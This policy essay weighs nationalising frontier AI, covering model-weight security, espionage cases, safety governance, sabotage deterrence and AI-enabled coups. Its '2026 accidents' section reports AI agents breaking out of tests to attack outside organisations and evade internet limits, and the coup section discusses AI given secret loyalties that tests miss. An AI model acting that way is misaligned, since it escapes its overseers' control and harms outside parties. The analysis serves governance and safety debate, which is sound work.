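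Part of that difference came from Switzerland's principles about data and languages. Another part probably comes from work done before the final training run. DeepSeek had spent years running experiments on its own large cluster before V3. A state that pays for a training run but not for that kind of earlier research will get a poor return, however well it manages the run.

The two pairs of models suggest that the public programmes lacked research skill as well as money, though two pairs aren't much evidence. Well-funded private developers have also fallen short. Meta had more money than any government programme, but its Llama models fell behind the rest of the industry and it had to start again with a new team.

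The United Arab Emirates' sovereign funds control well over $1 trillion, so the country could have afforded an AI programme on the scale of a leading developer's. That would have been a proper test of whether a state can run one competently. Instead, it kept Falcon, its own AI programme, small and bought shares in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic through its investment company MGX.

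## Security and safety under government control

A state that built or bought a frontier model would also have to stop other countries from stealing it. The need for this protection is the strongest practical argument for a state programme, because companies are used to defending themselves against criminals and competitors, and foreign intelligence services are much harder to keep out.

### What a thief would want

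A thief who copies a model's weights gets the finished model without paying to train it. RAND (2024) cited an estimate of $78 million for training GPT-4, while running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand word fragments. By RAND's count, at least one and arguably two of the most capable models of their time had already leaked irreversibly.

The weights are easier to guard because they are so large that a slow outgoing connection would greatly delay their theft. Two terabytes would take less than five hours to leave a data centre at one gigabit a second, but 185 days at one megabit a second. The slower connection can still carry about 20,000 words of text a second, which is plenty for a research group but far too little for millions of customers. A state that closed the commercial products could therefore guard the weights more tightly.

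Methods are harder to protect than weights because they exist in code, documents, conversations and people's memories. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reported that better algorithms had halved the compute needed for a given result about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, stealing two years of unpublished methods would help a rival as much as having eight times as many chips. The paper listed 44 ways to steal methods, compared with the 38 RAND listed for weights. Many involve no hacking, such as listening to a researcher who says too much at a conference.

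### RAND's five security levels

RAND sorted attackers into five classes by the resources behind a single operation, and for each class defined a security level that should stop it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later defined matching levels for methods, which the last column summarises.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough resources for one operation | What protecting methods requires |
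|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Basic security |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Good industry practice |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and disloyal employees | 10 people, several months, $1 million | Formal secrecy grades, separate networks, checks for disloyal staff |
| 4 | Leading intelligence services in their ordinary operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Shielded buildings, government-standard vetting, limits on travel and communication |
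| 5 | The same services pursuing a top priority | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | The same measures, with even stricter limits on what each person knows |

RAND interviewed 32 experts, who largely agreed about what weaker attackers could do but disagreed much more about what states could do. Most saw disloyal employees as a major risk. Some attacks are cheap. For example, a $180 USB cable can give an intruder full remote control of a computer.

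*Security*, an undated talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, noted that no developer publishes its security level and that some researchers still had model weights on their own laptops. The best recent public assessment, by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, is tentative. They thought that most frontier developers might already take the measures in the first two levels. Developers could probably reach the third while still looking like ordinary companies, but might need government help with the top two.

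When Anthropic adopted a stricter security standard in May 2025, it said the standard was not meant to stop state programmes that specifically targeted the company. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt at a detailed standard for the top security level, appeared only in 2026.

### Evidence of theft

Harris and Harris, whose company Gladstone AI advises on AI security, concluded from their 2025 interviews that China's Communist Party had "almost certainly" penetrated every American frontier developer. In an earlier investigation, insiders had told them that foreign states regularly stole the weights of leading models. One researcher described a running joke that his employer was the leading Chinese AI lab, because China was probably spying on all its work.

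A former OpenAI researcher guessed that the defences were weak because executives expected at most a mild punishment for poor security, but feared that they would lose the race if they slowed down to improve it. If he is right, the government would have to change the incentives, because better advice won't solve the problem.

Most of these sources are anonymous, and Harris and Harris redacted parts of their report, so outsiders can't check its most serious claims. A firm that advises on security also has some interest in finding that security is bad. But successful spies rarely leave public evidence, so the lack of proof is not very reassuring.

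The best-documented case of AI trade secret theft is at Google. ABC News' *Ex-Google software engineer charged with stealing AI technology* reported in March 2024 that Linwei Ding was accused of uploading hundreds of confidential files to a personal account while working with two companies in China. According to prosecutors, a colleague scanned his badge so that he would appear to be in the office while he was in China. In January 2026, a jury convicted him of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets.

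A more recent case, at OpenAI, is unproven. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) sets out the charge against Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who joined the company in July 2025. Around 30 September, staff found a recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room, about two days after someone put it there. OpenAI said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data, according to CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*.

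Prosecutors charged Alfozan with intercepting conversations, not with spying for a state. The Standard's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* reports that they suggested he might have wanted to help his own business, a foreign government, or both. They also said that a member of the Saudi royal family had tried to recruit him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, mentioned the case while warning about espionage, but Asianet Newsable noted that he did not call it state-sponsored.

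On 24 November a judge allowed Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond. His lawyers claimed that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working for Saudi Arabia (Bot Mutiny, *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room*, 2026). Prosecutors replied that the investigation was not over. His trial is scheduled for 20 January 2027 (Constantin, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*, 2026).

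Whoever planted the recorder could have used it to learn about methods and plans, but not to copy the weights. Governments ban personal electronics from their secure rooms and have technicians search the rooms for bugs, so this kind of attack would be harder there. OpenAI could adopt the same measures without being nationalised.

### Governments lose secrets too

The Manhattan Project had fences, censors and military police, yet Soviet intelligence had at least three sources at Los Alamos. One of them, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, passed on a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. The first Soviet bomb, tested four years later, was a close copy.

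In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management discovered that intruders had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people. American officials blamed China. The records included security-clearance applications, which list applicants' debts, foreign relatives and past troubles. A state AI programme that vetted every researcher would create similar files, which would help a foreign intelligence service find people to bribe or blackmail.

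Vetting doesn't catch everyone. Edward Snowden was a contractor with a top-secret clearance when he copied a huge number of documents from the National Security Agency and gave them to journalists in 2013. Three years later, someone took a large collection of hacking tools from the CIA. The CIA's own review found that the agency didn't notice the theft until WikiLeaks began publishing the tools in 2017, and that it might never have noticed if the thief had secretly given them to a foreign state.

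These cases show that a state can lose something even when it owns and guards it. They don't prove that governments are worse than companies at keeping secrets, because intelligence agencies face the best attackers in the world, and people hear more about their failures than their successes. Governments can also keep secrets for years. The US Air Force flew its F-117 stealth aircraft for seven years before admitting that it existed. A state's real advantages are its intelligence files, counterspies and power to imprison people who leak, and it can use most of these to protect a private company as well.

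A takeover would change security little at first, since the weights would be in the same buildings with the same staff. Harris and Harris argued that a national project needed a new data centre with security built in from the start. Existing data centres contain Chinese-made parts that someone could have tampered with, and finding other suppliers would take years.

### What secrecy costs

The main way to protect methods is compartmentalisation, which means letting people know only what their own work requires. Suppose that each of a thousand researchers has a 0.1% chance of passing secrets to a foreign state in a given year. If everyone knows everything, there is a 63% chance that all the secrets are exposed that year. If the laboratory divides the researchers into ten sealed groups of a hundred, the chance that somebody leaks is still 63%, but the chance that any particular group's secrets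 are exposed is below 10%.

Dividing researchers into separate groups means they can talk to far fewer colleagues. A thousand people can form 499,500 pairs, but only 49,500 if they are split into ten separate groups of a hundred. Most of the lost conversations would have been unproductive, but nobody can tell in advance which would have produced a new idea or exposed a mistake.

In *Los Alamos from Below*, a 1975 lecture, the physicist Richard Feynman described young technicians at Los Alamos who ran calculations on punched-card machines without knowing what the numbers were for. After Feynman got permission to tell them, they began to improve the methods themselves and work at night. They solved nine problems in three months, compared with three in the previous nine months. Openness probably accounts for only part of the ninefold gain, because the group also found ways to run several problems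 at once.

Secrecy also kept workers at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge from learning that enriched uranium dissolved in water can start a chain reaction with much less material than a bomb needs, so they were storing it unsafely. A visiting physicist from Los Alamos noticed, and the army then let Feynman explain the physics to the plant's engineers. Something similar could happen in an AI laboratory if one team found that a safety test was unreliable but wasn't allowed to tell the team that depended on it.

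Openness also creates security risks. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, insisted on seminars where scientists could discuss the whole bomb, so Klaus Fuchs, a physicist spying for the Soviet Union, could hear what they said.

A programme doesn't have to protect everything equally. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought an organisation might reasonably choose the fourth level for its weights and only the second for its methods. That would suit a state that cares most about keeping dangerous models from criminals and hostile governments. A state that wants a long lead over China would also have to protect its methods and accept the full slowdown in research.

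### The accidents of 2026

Companies have also failed to control their own models. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, according to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. METR, which tests frontier models, investigated and reported that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had taken part in the attack.

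At the end of July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations in badly configured tests dating back to April. In September an OpenAI agent got around limits on its internet access during training.

Both companies slowed some of their work afterwards. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, stopped more of it in September, and shelved a model it had planned to release in October. Anthropic halted its external cybersecurity tests. So private developers can stop, at least for a while. But in February Anthropic had rewritten its safety policy and dropped its pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. It would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

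### Would a state be more careful?

A government programme has no shareholders and can survive without customers, so it could wait much longer than a private company. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* adds that a single project could set one threshold for pausing, without the risk that a less careful domestic competitor would overtake it.

This advantage depends on officials believing they have time. The same paper notes that several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed exaggerated reports of German and Soviet progress for the project's lack of caution. Officials who think a foreign rival is close behind would feel much the same pressure as a company does.

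A state programme would also regulate itself, and the American record on this is mixed. Until 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Congress then split it up because the two jobs conflicted. The nuclear weapons plants still largely supervised themselves. In June 1989 federal agents raided Rocky Flats, a plutonium plant in Colorado that a contractor ran for the Energy Department. The contractor later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes.

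Secrecy makes it easier for a government to hide its mistakes. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the widows of three civilians killed in an Air Force bomber crash asked to see the accident report. The Supreme Court let the government withhold it to protect military secrets. The report, made public decades later, described poor maintenance and contained very little that was secret. Hugging Face could announce that it had been attacked, but if a state programme's agents broke into a military contractor, the contractor might not be allowed to tell anyone.

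### Seven safety features

*Safety Features* proposes seven features meant to make a centralised US AGI project safer, but takes no position on whether the United States should centralise AGI development. Its priorities are to keep assessing how hard it is to control AI smarter than people, to keep the option of stopping, and to plan from the start for what happens if the project succeeds.

| Feature | How it would work | What it depends on |
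|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Teams report every quarter, whenever compute grows by a set amount, and whenever a model shows a listed capability | Leaders who set strict thresholds |
| Emergency pauses | Any technical employee can halt a training run; longer pauses need senior approval | Staff who trust that nobody will punish them |
| Expert board | Members approve or forbid new training and new uses of a model | An act of Congress, and independent appointments |
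| Audit and risk monitoring | A special inspector checks compliance; a separate team estimates the risk of catastrophe | The inspector's legal powers; leaders who act on the estimates |
| Intelligence and crisis planning | An office separate from the builders tracks rivals and prepares for emergencies | Leaders who accept unwelcome findings |
| Verification research | A national laboratory develops ways to check that countries obey limits on AI | Funding; it can work outside the main project |
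| Limits on automated research | The board approves how much authority AI researchers get and how far they may speed up the work | Enough people to check what they do |

For urgent reports, the paper suggests copying CRITIC, the government's system for sending critical intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the average delay from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. Employees who disagreed with a safety decision could have someone else argue their case, so that their managers would not know who had complained.

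The pause rule would let any employee halt training, much as anyone on a Toyota production line can stop the line. One designated person would carry out the halt, and would stay away from the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. Whoever asked for the halt might have to justify it within an hour. According to the paper, a saboteur could abuse this power, but the lost time should be bearable. If a thousand employees each stopped training for an hour once a year, the project would lose 42 days a year, or about four if each did so once in ten years.

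The board would vote before training, after the first stage of training, before staff used the model, and before the model got access to anything new. Each time, the technical teams would have to provide evidence that it was safe to continue, and a supermajority would have to agree. According to the paper, nobody can yet provide such evidence for models much more advanced than today's. A project that followed its own rules would therefore have to pause, perhaps for a long time, which leaders who wanted to win a race would try to avoid.

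The last feature has a similar drawback. If AI researchers made the work 30 times as fast, people might need 30 times as many hours to review it. The paper therefore recommends a hard limit on the speed-up.

Most of the seven features would do little if the project's leaders didn't want them. Leaders could set the reporting thresholds too high, ignore the risk estimates, or describe a new use of a model as an old one. Congress can give the board and the inspector more protection by writing their powers into law. The paper bases the board mainly on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five Senate-confirmed members, no more than three of them from the same party. That board can only make recommendations, whereas the AGI board could forbid a training run.

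But a president can get round such laws. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the notice the law requires. That June he dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which the paper also uses as a model.

The reports would also go mainly to the board, the auditors and the executive branch, so an employee whom they all ignored would need someone else to tell. The paper proposes stronger protection for whistleblowers, including contractors. Congress could also let employees take classified warnings directly to its committees. A year without a halted run or a complaint would probably mean that staff had stopped trusting the system.

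### Why naval reactors have been safe

The US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme is the best evidence that a government can regulate itself well while working in secret and competing with a rival. The programme says it has accumulated more than 7,000 reactor-years of operation without a reactor accident since the submarine *Nautilus* first sailed under nuclear power in 1955. Outsiders have checked some of its work. In 1991, for example, the Government Accountability Office found that safety practices at its facilities were adequate. Two American nuclear submarines have sunk, *Thresher* in 1963 and *Scorpion* in 1968, but investigators did not blame a reactor accident for either loss.

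Admiral Hyman Rickover ran the programme from its start in the late 1940s until 1982. His organisation was responsible for each reactor from its design to its disposal, so it could not blame another department when something went wrong. He interviewed officers himself before letting them serve on nuclear ships, and kept representatives at shipyards and laboratories who reported directly to him. His engineers ran a full-size prototype on land before *Nautilus* went to sea. His successors have served eight-year terms, long enough to deal with the results of their own decisions.

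State ownership alone can't explain this record. The Soviet navy's reactors also belonged to a secretive state that was racing a rival, but accidents on the submarines *K-19* in 1961 and *K-431* in 1985 killed sailors.

The Americans also had strong reasons to be careful. Crews lived a few metres from the reactor, and foreign governments would probably have closed their ports to nuclear ships after one serious accident. The staff of an AI programme would be less exposed, because an agent that escapes from a test usually harms people outside the programme.

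Reactors are also easier to make safe than frontier models. Physicists could calculate how a reactor would behave, and Rickover spent decades improving one basic type, cooled by pressurised water. AI developers release new models every few months and can't reliably predict how each one will behave. A state AI programme could copy Rickover's undivided responsibility, his inspectors and his successors' long terms, but it would have to let its rivals move faster if it also copied his caution about new designs.

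## Rival states, allies and power at home

Whether a state can be this cautious depends on how its rivals react. A successful programme could be more dangerous than a failed one, which would mostly waste money and time. Success would give a single government a capability that other states might fear and that its own citizens might be unable to restrain.

### Racing faster or buying time

A leading AI company wants foreign customers. But if a government takes over its country's AI developers, classifies their research and announces a race to AGI, other governments have reason to expect it to use AGI against them. They are then likely to spend more, test less and hide their work, which alarms the first government in turn.

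Fears that a rival is ahead do harm even when they are wrong. In the late 1950s many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Satellite photographs showed in 1961 that it had only a handful, but by then the United States had committed to building a much larger force. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) saw secrecy as a key cause of such panics.

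*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a race in which each team can move faster by taking less care. In the model, the danger can rise with the number of teams and with how much each team would hate another to win. Nationalisation could therefore lower the danger by merging domestic developers into fewer teams, but raise it by turning a commercial race into a more hostile contest between states.

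People who favour a national programme reply that a secure lead gives it time for caution, but that time shrinks if the programme provokes its rival into speeding up. Suppose a programme is 12 months ahead and its leaders want to pause for six months of safety tests. If the rival continues at its old speed, the programme still has a six-month lead when the tests end. If the rival doubles its speed in response, it catches up by the time they end. With the seven-month average gap between American and Chinese models, a doubling of China's pace would leave three and a half months for tests.

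Someone also has to be willing to give up some of the country's lead over its rivals. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025), who work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants a worldwide halt to frontier AI, doubted that a national project would go well. They rated the risks of a US national project as high for losing control of the AI, for war and for lasting authoritarian rule, and as low only for misuse by terrorists and other outsiders. They also rated the risk of losing control as high under a lightly regulated private industry, but rated war and authoritarian rule as medium risks. These ratings are their own judgements and they already favoured a halt, but the comparison shows what they think a government would gain by taking over (fewer people with access to dangerous models) and what it would risk (a more frightened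 rival).

### The argument that rivals would sabotage the programme

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that a rival state would act before the race ended. Dan Hendrycks, a safety researcher, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of a company that prepares data for AI developers.

One argument that states would deter each other from building superintelligence starts from the claim that it could give its owner a decisive military advantage. A state might reach it suddenly by having thousands of AI systems do AI research without people, which could turn a small lead into a huge one within months. Suppose the United States is about to try this. If it succeeds and keeps control of the AI, China is at its mercy. If it loses control, the AI might destroy China along with everyone else. China would consider both outcomes worse than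 the risks of attacking the project, so it would attack or threaten to. The United States would hold back rather than fight a war. China would also hold back, because the United States could sabotage a Chinese project.

Hendrycks and colleagues called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They expected attacks to escalate in steps. A rival would begin by spying, then covertly corrupt training runs, then launch open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and bomb the data centres only as a last resort. To keep MAIM stable, they wanted governments to agree in advance on what each step means, build data centres away from cities, and allow inspections.

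This led them to oppose a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. An enormous cluster in the desert would be easy to see from space, and the plan assumes that China would not try to stop the United States from finishing it. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defended the theory after widespread criticism, arguing that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage.

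Much of that criticism concerned the comparison with nuclear weapons. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney argued that nuclear deterrence works because everyone can recognise an attack, see it coming, know who launched it, and be confident of hitting back. They thought AI lacks, or might lack, these features. They also questioned whether superintelligence would lead to domination, since progress might be gradual, China could steal the model, and a country with working nuclear missiles could still deter an attack. A commenter writing as a co-author of the theory replied that the gap between the two countries is what matters, and that automated research could turn a lead of a few months into a very large one.

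### Seeing the programme, stopping it and avoiding war

A rival has to know when to act, but progress towards superintelligence comes in many small steps, none of which is obviously worth a war. The commenter proposed fully automated AI research as the line nobody may cross, and expected it to take months and be noticeable. But companies are approaching that line gradually. Anthropic estimates that Claude already led a quarter of the company's research in August, and nobody has said whether China should threaten an attack when that share reaches 50%, 80% or 99%.

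Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, expected China to be able to follow technical progress inside American projects because the projects' security is too weak to prevent it. He also noted that many influential people in China doubt that current methods lead to superintelligence. Chinese leaders might therefore know about this progress and still not react.

A state programme would change this by improving security. Barnett and Scher pointed out that the theory depends on security strong enough to keep models from terrorists but weak enough for rival states to watch and sabotage the work. That is roughly the third level on RAND's scale, whereas a competent state programme would aim for the fourth or fifth. The more secure the programme became, the more its rivals would have to guess what it was doing, and they might assume the worst.

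Deterrence by sabotage also rests on the assumption, identified in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, that a rival can detect dangerous progress and interrupt it in a way that prevents smarter-than-human AI. Wildeford and Delaney replied that a government can rebuild data centres, move training elsewhere, spread it over many sites or put it underground. A programme that lost half its chips in an attack and then grew 2.5-fold a year, as leading clusters have, would be back to its old size in about nine months. If it lost nine-tenths, recovery would take two and a half years. A state that had merged its developers at one site would be far easier to set back than five companies with data centres across the country.

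Nuclear history suggests that sabotage delays a determined state without stopping it. The computer worm Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2009. Iran replaced them and soon produced more enriched uranium than before. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began a secret programme to enrich uranium.

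War is another risk. The US nuclear policy of 2018 implied that Washington might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney thought China's leaders might choose to risk American domination rather than nuclear war. If so, China's threat would not be credible. They described an alternative in which the United States protects its data centres, hides its progress and promises massive retaliation, but considered this risky too.

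The theory is more convincing about small attacks than large ones. Spying and covert sabotage are cheap and easy to deny, so a national programme should expect both from the day officials announce it. Fear of such attacks is much less likely to make both countries stop, particularly as each would have to believe the other could see its progress, cripple its project and accept the consequences.

### Allies who supply chips or buy models

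American allies have less reason than rivals do to fear an American programme, but the programme would depend on their factories. Belfield thought they would prefer to join it, sharing the cost in return for access. If the United States refused, they could withhold machines and chips and start their own project. He found that threat only partly credible, because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on American protection against China. The threat might still win them a place in the programme, since even a short interruption in supply would reduce the American lead.

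An ally can also respond by building its own AI. British scientists worked on the Manhattan Project, but in 1946 Congress passed a law that cut Britain off from American nuclear research. Britain tested its own bomb six years later. Few allies could build frontier AI on their own, given Leicht's estimate of what it would cost them together, but several could build models a year or so behind the frontier.

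Countries that only buy American models would have to decide whether to trust a supplier that was part of the US government. Frazier (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty*, distinguished strong AI sovereignty, in which a country controls its own data, chips, talent and energy, from a weaker kind in which trusted allies supply some of them. He argued that the United States was pushing other countries towards the strong kind. In January 2025 the Biden administration limited exports of AI chips to most of the world, leaving 18 countries with largely unrestricted access, but the Trump administration dropped the rule that May. Frazier also reported that Canada and other countries had become wary of buying F-35 fighters that the United States would maintain.

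He feared that states pursuing strong sovereignty would favour military uses and neglect medicine, education and openly shared research. He acknowledged that most would still need foreign chips and talent, so their independence would be incomplete. Customers can react faster than governments can build laboratories. A foreign bank or ministry could move to an open-weight Chinese model and run it on its own computers, where neither Washington nor Beijing could switch it off. Contracts requiring allies' hospitals and armies to keep a second model ready would be an early sign that those allies had lost trust.

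### Seizing power with fewer people

Seizing power has always required other people's help. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Some of the soldiers deliberately moved slowly, while 190 members got into the chamber and voted against martial law. He lifted it about six hours after declaring it. If his troops had been machines that obeyed only him, he might have succeeded.

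Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove this protection. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to them alone. People inside an AI project could give its systems secret loyalties that tests fail to reveal. A few senior people could also keep exclusive access to AI that is better than any human at weapons design, planning, persuasion and hacking, and use it to gain power until nobody could stop them. The plotters might be heads of state, generals or executives, and they could succeed even in an established democracy.

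The more people an unlawful order has to pass through, the more likely it is that someone will refuse. Suppose it has to pass through 50 people, each with a 5% chance of refusing and raising the alarm. The chance that nobody refuses is about 8%. If AI that never refuses replaces 45 of them, that chance rises to 77%. Real people also watch each other, so one refusal can lead to many more.

This danger depends on AI that doesn't exist yet. Armies still consist mostly of people, and replacing them with machines would take years and be hard to hide. Plotters would also need AI that obeyed them reliably, and the agents that broke out of their tests in 2026 disobeyed even their own developers. But a government wouldn't need robots to read its opponents' messages with AI or to have AI do the work of officials who resign in protest, so it could do either much sooner.

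Nationalisation would make some of the steps easier and others harder.

| Step towards seizing power | Private developers | State programme | Effect of nationalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the best model from everyone else | Loses revenue; rivals soon have something similar | Officials can classify it | Easier |
| Replace soldiers and officials with AI | A company can only offer to sell such systems | The head of government can order it | Easier |
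| Hide the plan | Courts, regulators and journalists can ask questions | Secrecy laws keep them out and punish leaks | Easier |
| Build in a secret loyalty | A few engineers might manage it with little outside inspection | Vetting may catch a disloyal engineer, but not one acting on orders | Harder for staff, easier for leaders |
| Use the model against the government | Executives control the model | Officials can dismiss the executives | Harder |

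Nationalisation protects the country from a rogue company executive but exposes it more to a rogue president. In modern times, generals and elected leaders have overthrown constitutions much more often than companies have. The best-known company to conquer a country, the East India Company, did so with its own army more than two centuries ago. This history isn't conclusive, because frontier AI could give executives power that no modern company has had, but it supports not giving any government sole possession of the strongest models.

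Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommended that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that one secret loyalty could not spread through all those systems. A government that merged its AI developers into one programme could no longer do this.

### Owner, customer and regulator

A state that nationalised frontier AI would be owner, customer and regulator at once. Its treasury would gain from releasing a model that its regulators might have to hold back, and its armed forces might want the model first and without limits. If delaying a release by three months cost a developer of Anthropic's size a tenth of its sales over those months, the treasury would lose about $1.7 billion.

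The US government already combines two of these roles in the defence industry, as Bostrom (2025) describes in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*. It is the main customer of companies such as Lockheed Martin. It also grants their staff security clearances, places its own employees in their factories to check quality, and can block foreign investors. It typically owns none of their shares. But those companies have boards that can refuse a contract or sue, as Anthropic did when the Pentagon blacklisted it. After nationalisation, a dispute between the Pentagon and the laboratory would be an argument among officials, which the president would settle.

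A government that both runs and regulates AI could reduce the conflict of interest by making the regulator separate from the programme, as many countries did with telephone companies. Many governments used to own the national telephone operator while writing the rules for its competitors. In a 1997 World Trade Organization agreement, dozens of them promised to keep the regulator separate from every operator. This helped partly because private competitors complained when a regulator favoured the state's company. A country that had put all its AI developers into one programme would have no domestic competitor to complain. Separation also does little to check the armed forces, since in the United States the president both commands them and appoints the regulators.

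### Open global investment

Bostrom proposed leaving AGI to one or more companies and letting investors worldwide buy shares in them. Foreign governments, including rivals such as China, could also invest, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. The companies could reserve the shares with more votes for citizens of countries that accepted rules on responsible AI. The host government would regulate safety and could stop a dangerous product. In return, it would promise not to seize the companies, tax them punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares.

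He claimed several advantages over a national project. Investors would pay, and officials would rely on established property law instead of designing a new institution. The company and the government could each restrain the other. Foreign elites would profit from the company's success, so they would have less reason to race against or sabotage it.

He also thought the model fairer, because an American national project would exclude 95.8% of the world's people from ownership. He compared the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. Worldwide share ownership scores about 0.90 to 0.92, while a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score 0.96. But although share ownership includes more countries, it gives the very rich more influence. The richest 1% of people own almost half of the world's wealth, whereas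 1% of the world's people would hold 24% of the stakes in the American project.

The weakest point is the government's promise, which it would be most tempted to break when the company became enormously profitable or essential to national security. That is also when investors would most need protection. Bostrom therefore suggested placing data centres and copies of the weights abroad, and giving foreign governments a way to shut down American data centres if Washington seized the company. These measures would deter a seizure, but they would also put the weights within reach of more spies, and Congress seems very unlikely to accept a foreign power to shut down American data centres. Bostrom conceded that rival states might run their own projects even if they owned shares, because the United States could still refuse to sell them the best models.

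Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 brought the industry closer to his model. The export controls on the company's Fable 5 model showed that a foreign investor could hold its shares and still lose access to the product.

### An allied partnership

Belfield preferred a joint programme of the US government, its democratic allies and the leading companies. He compared it to the F-35 fighter programme, in which several countries share costs and receive different levels of access. The partners would order the next generation of chips in advance, build a cluster in the United States and train one frontier model as a trial. If that went well, they would pay for a larger one. Later, chipmakers would sell their best chips to the partnership first, or perhaps only to it, so that private developers would have to join or work on smaller models. Users in member countries would get access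 online or through licensed organisations that held copies of the weights.

He ranked this partnership against a private and a national project, with 1 as the best.

| Property | Private | National | Allied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Avoids a hostile race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

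The national project ranks first only on security. He argued that a partnership would make misuse harder because more governments would have to know what the partnership was doing. An American president could hardly persuade several allies and companies to join a secret surprise attack, so China would have less reason to fear one. The partners would also have to give each other evidence about training runs and safety tests, and could show China an edited version of it.

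His argument about cost has weakened. He doubted that companies could pay for a trillion-dollar cluster, but their spending plans for 2026 suggest that they need governments less than he expected. The companies also have more to lose by joining.

He ranked the partnership as the least feasible of the three, but its most serious weakness is who would make the decisions. He expected the US government to decide and to notify or consult the allies, whose real power would be to leave. That power would shrink once they had delivered their chips and money to a cluster on American soil, because they could then slow the next expansion but not stop the United States from using what it already had. The allies would need a vote or a technical veto to restrain Washington, and he thought they were unlikely to get a vote.

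### Safeguards that outsiders can check

A state could run a national programme under limits that outsiders can verify, the simplest of which is a law. Congress could openly authorise an AI programme, state its purposes, cap its spending and computing, and let the authority expire unless Congress votes to renew it. By contrast, only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and Harry Truman was not told about it as vice president. Anyone could read such a law, and independent analysts could compare its cap on computing with satellite images and electricity use. A majority loyal to the president might renew the programme without scrutiny, so a law works best alongside other checks.

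Inspectors need protection from the people they inspect. The president can dismiss inspectors general but not the Comptroller General, who heads the Government Accountability Office for a single 15-year term and can be removed only by Congress. Congress could give an AI inspector the same protection. But the Supreme Court ruled in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an official whom Congress can remove may not exercise executive power, so such an inspector could examine the programme and publish findings but could not halt a training run. To show outsiders that the inspections were real, the inspector could publish the date of every visit and every refusal of access.

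To prevent any one person from using a model alone, the programme would encrypt the weights and divide the key so that, for example, any three of five holders could unlock them together. If each holder independently had a 10% chance of giving in to an improper demand, the chance of at least three giving in would be less than 1%. The chance of at least three being unreachable in an emergency would be equally small if each were independently unreachable 10% of the time. But if the president appointed all five, they might all give in together, and dividing the key would provide almost no protection. Congress, the courts and an outside institution should therefore each choose some of the holders.

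Encryption stops protecting the weights once the model is running, because the chips have to use the decrypted weights. Belfield described chips that would not begin a large training run until every party had approved it. Bostrom proposed data centres that work only while enough key holders keep sending signed messages, so that the holders could withdraw consent later. Engineers would still have to make such systems secure. An inspector could test them by asking the programme to start a run with one approval missing and checking whether the system blocks it.

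Published limits on use would list what the programme must never do, such as spy on Americans without a warrant, produce political propaganda or help a leader stay in office unlawfully. Outside testers could ask the model for forbidden help and publish how often it gave any. They would need to know that they were testing the same model that officials used. An inspector could check this by comparing the two models' cryptographic fingerprints, short codes computed from the weights that change if anyone alters them. If officials refused to allow the comparison, legislators would have good reason to withhold the programme's next payment.
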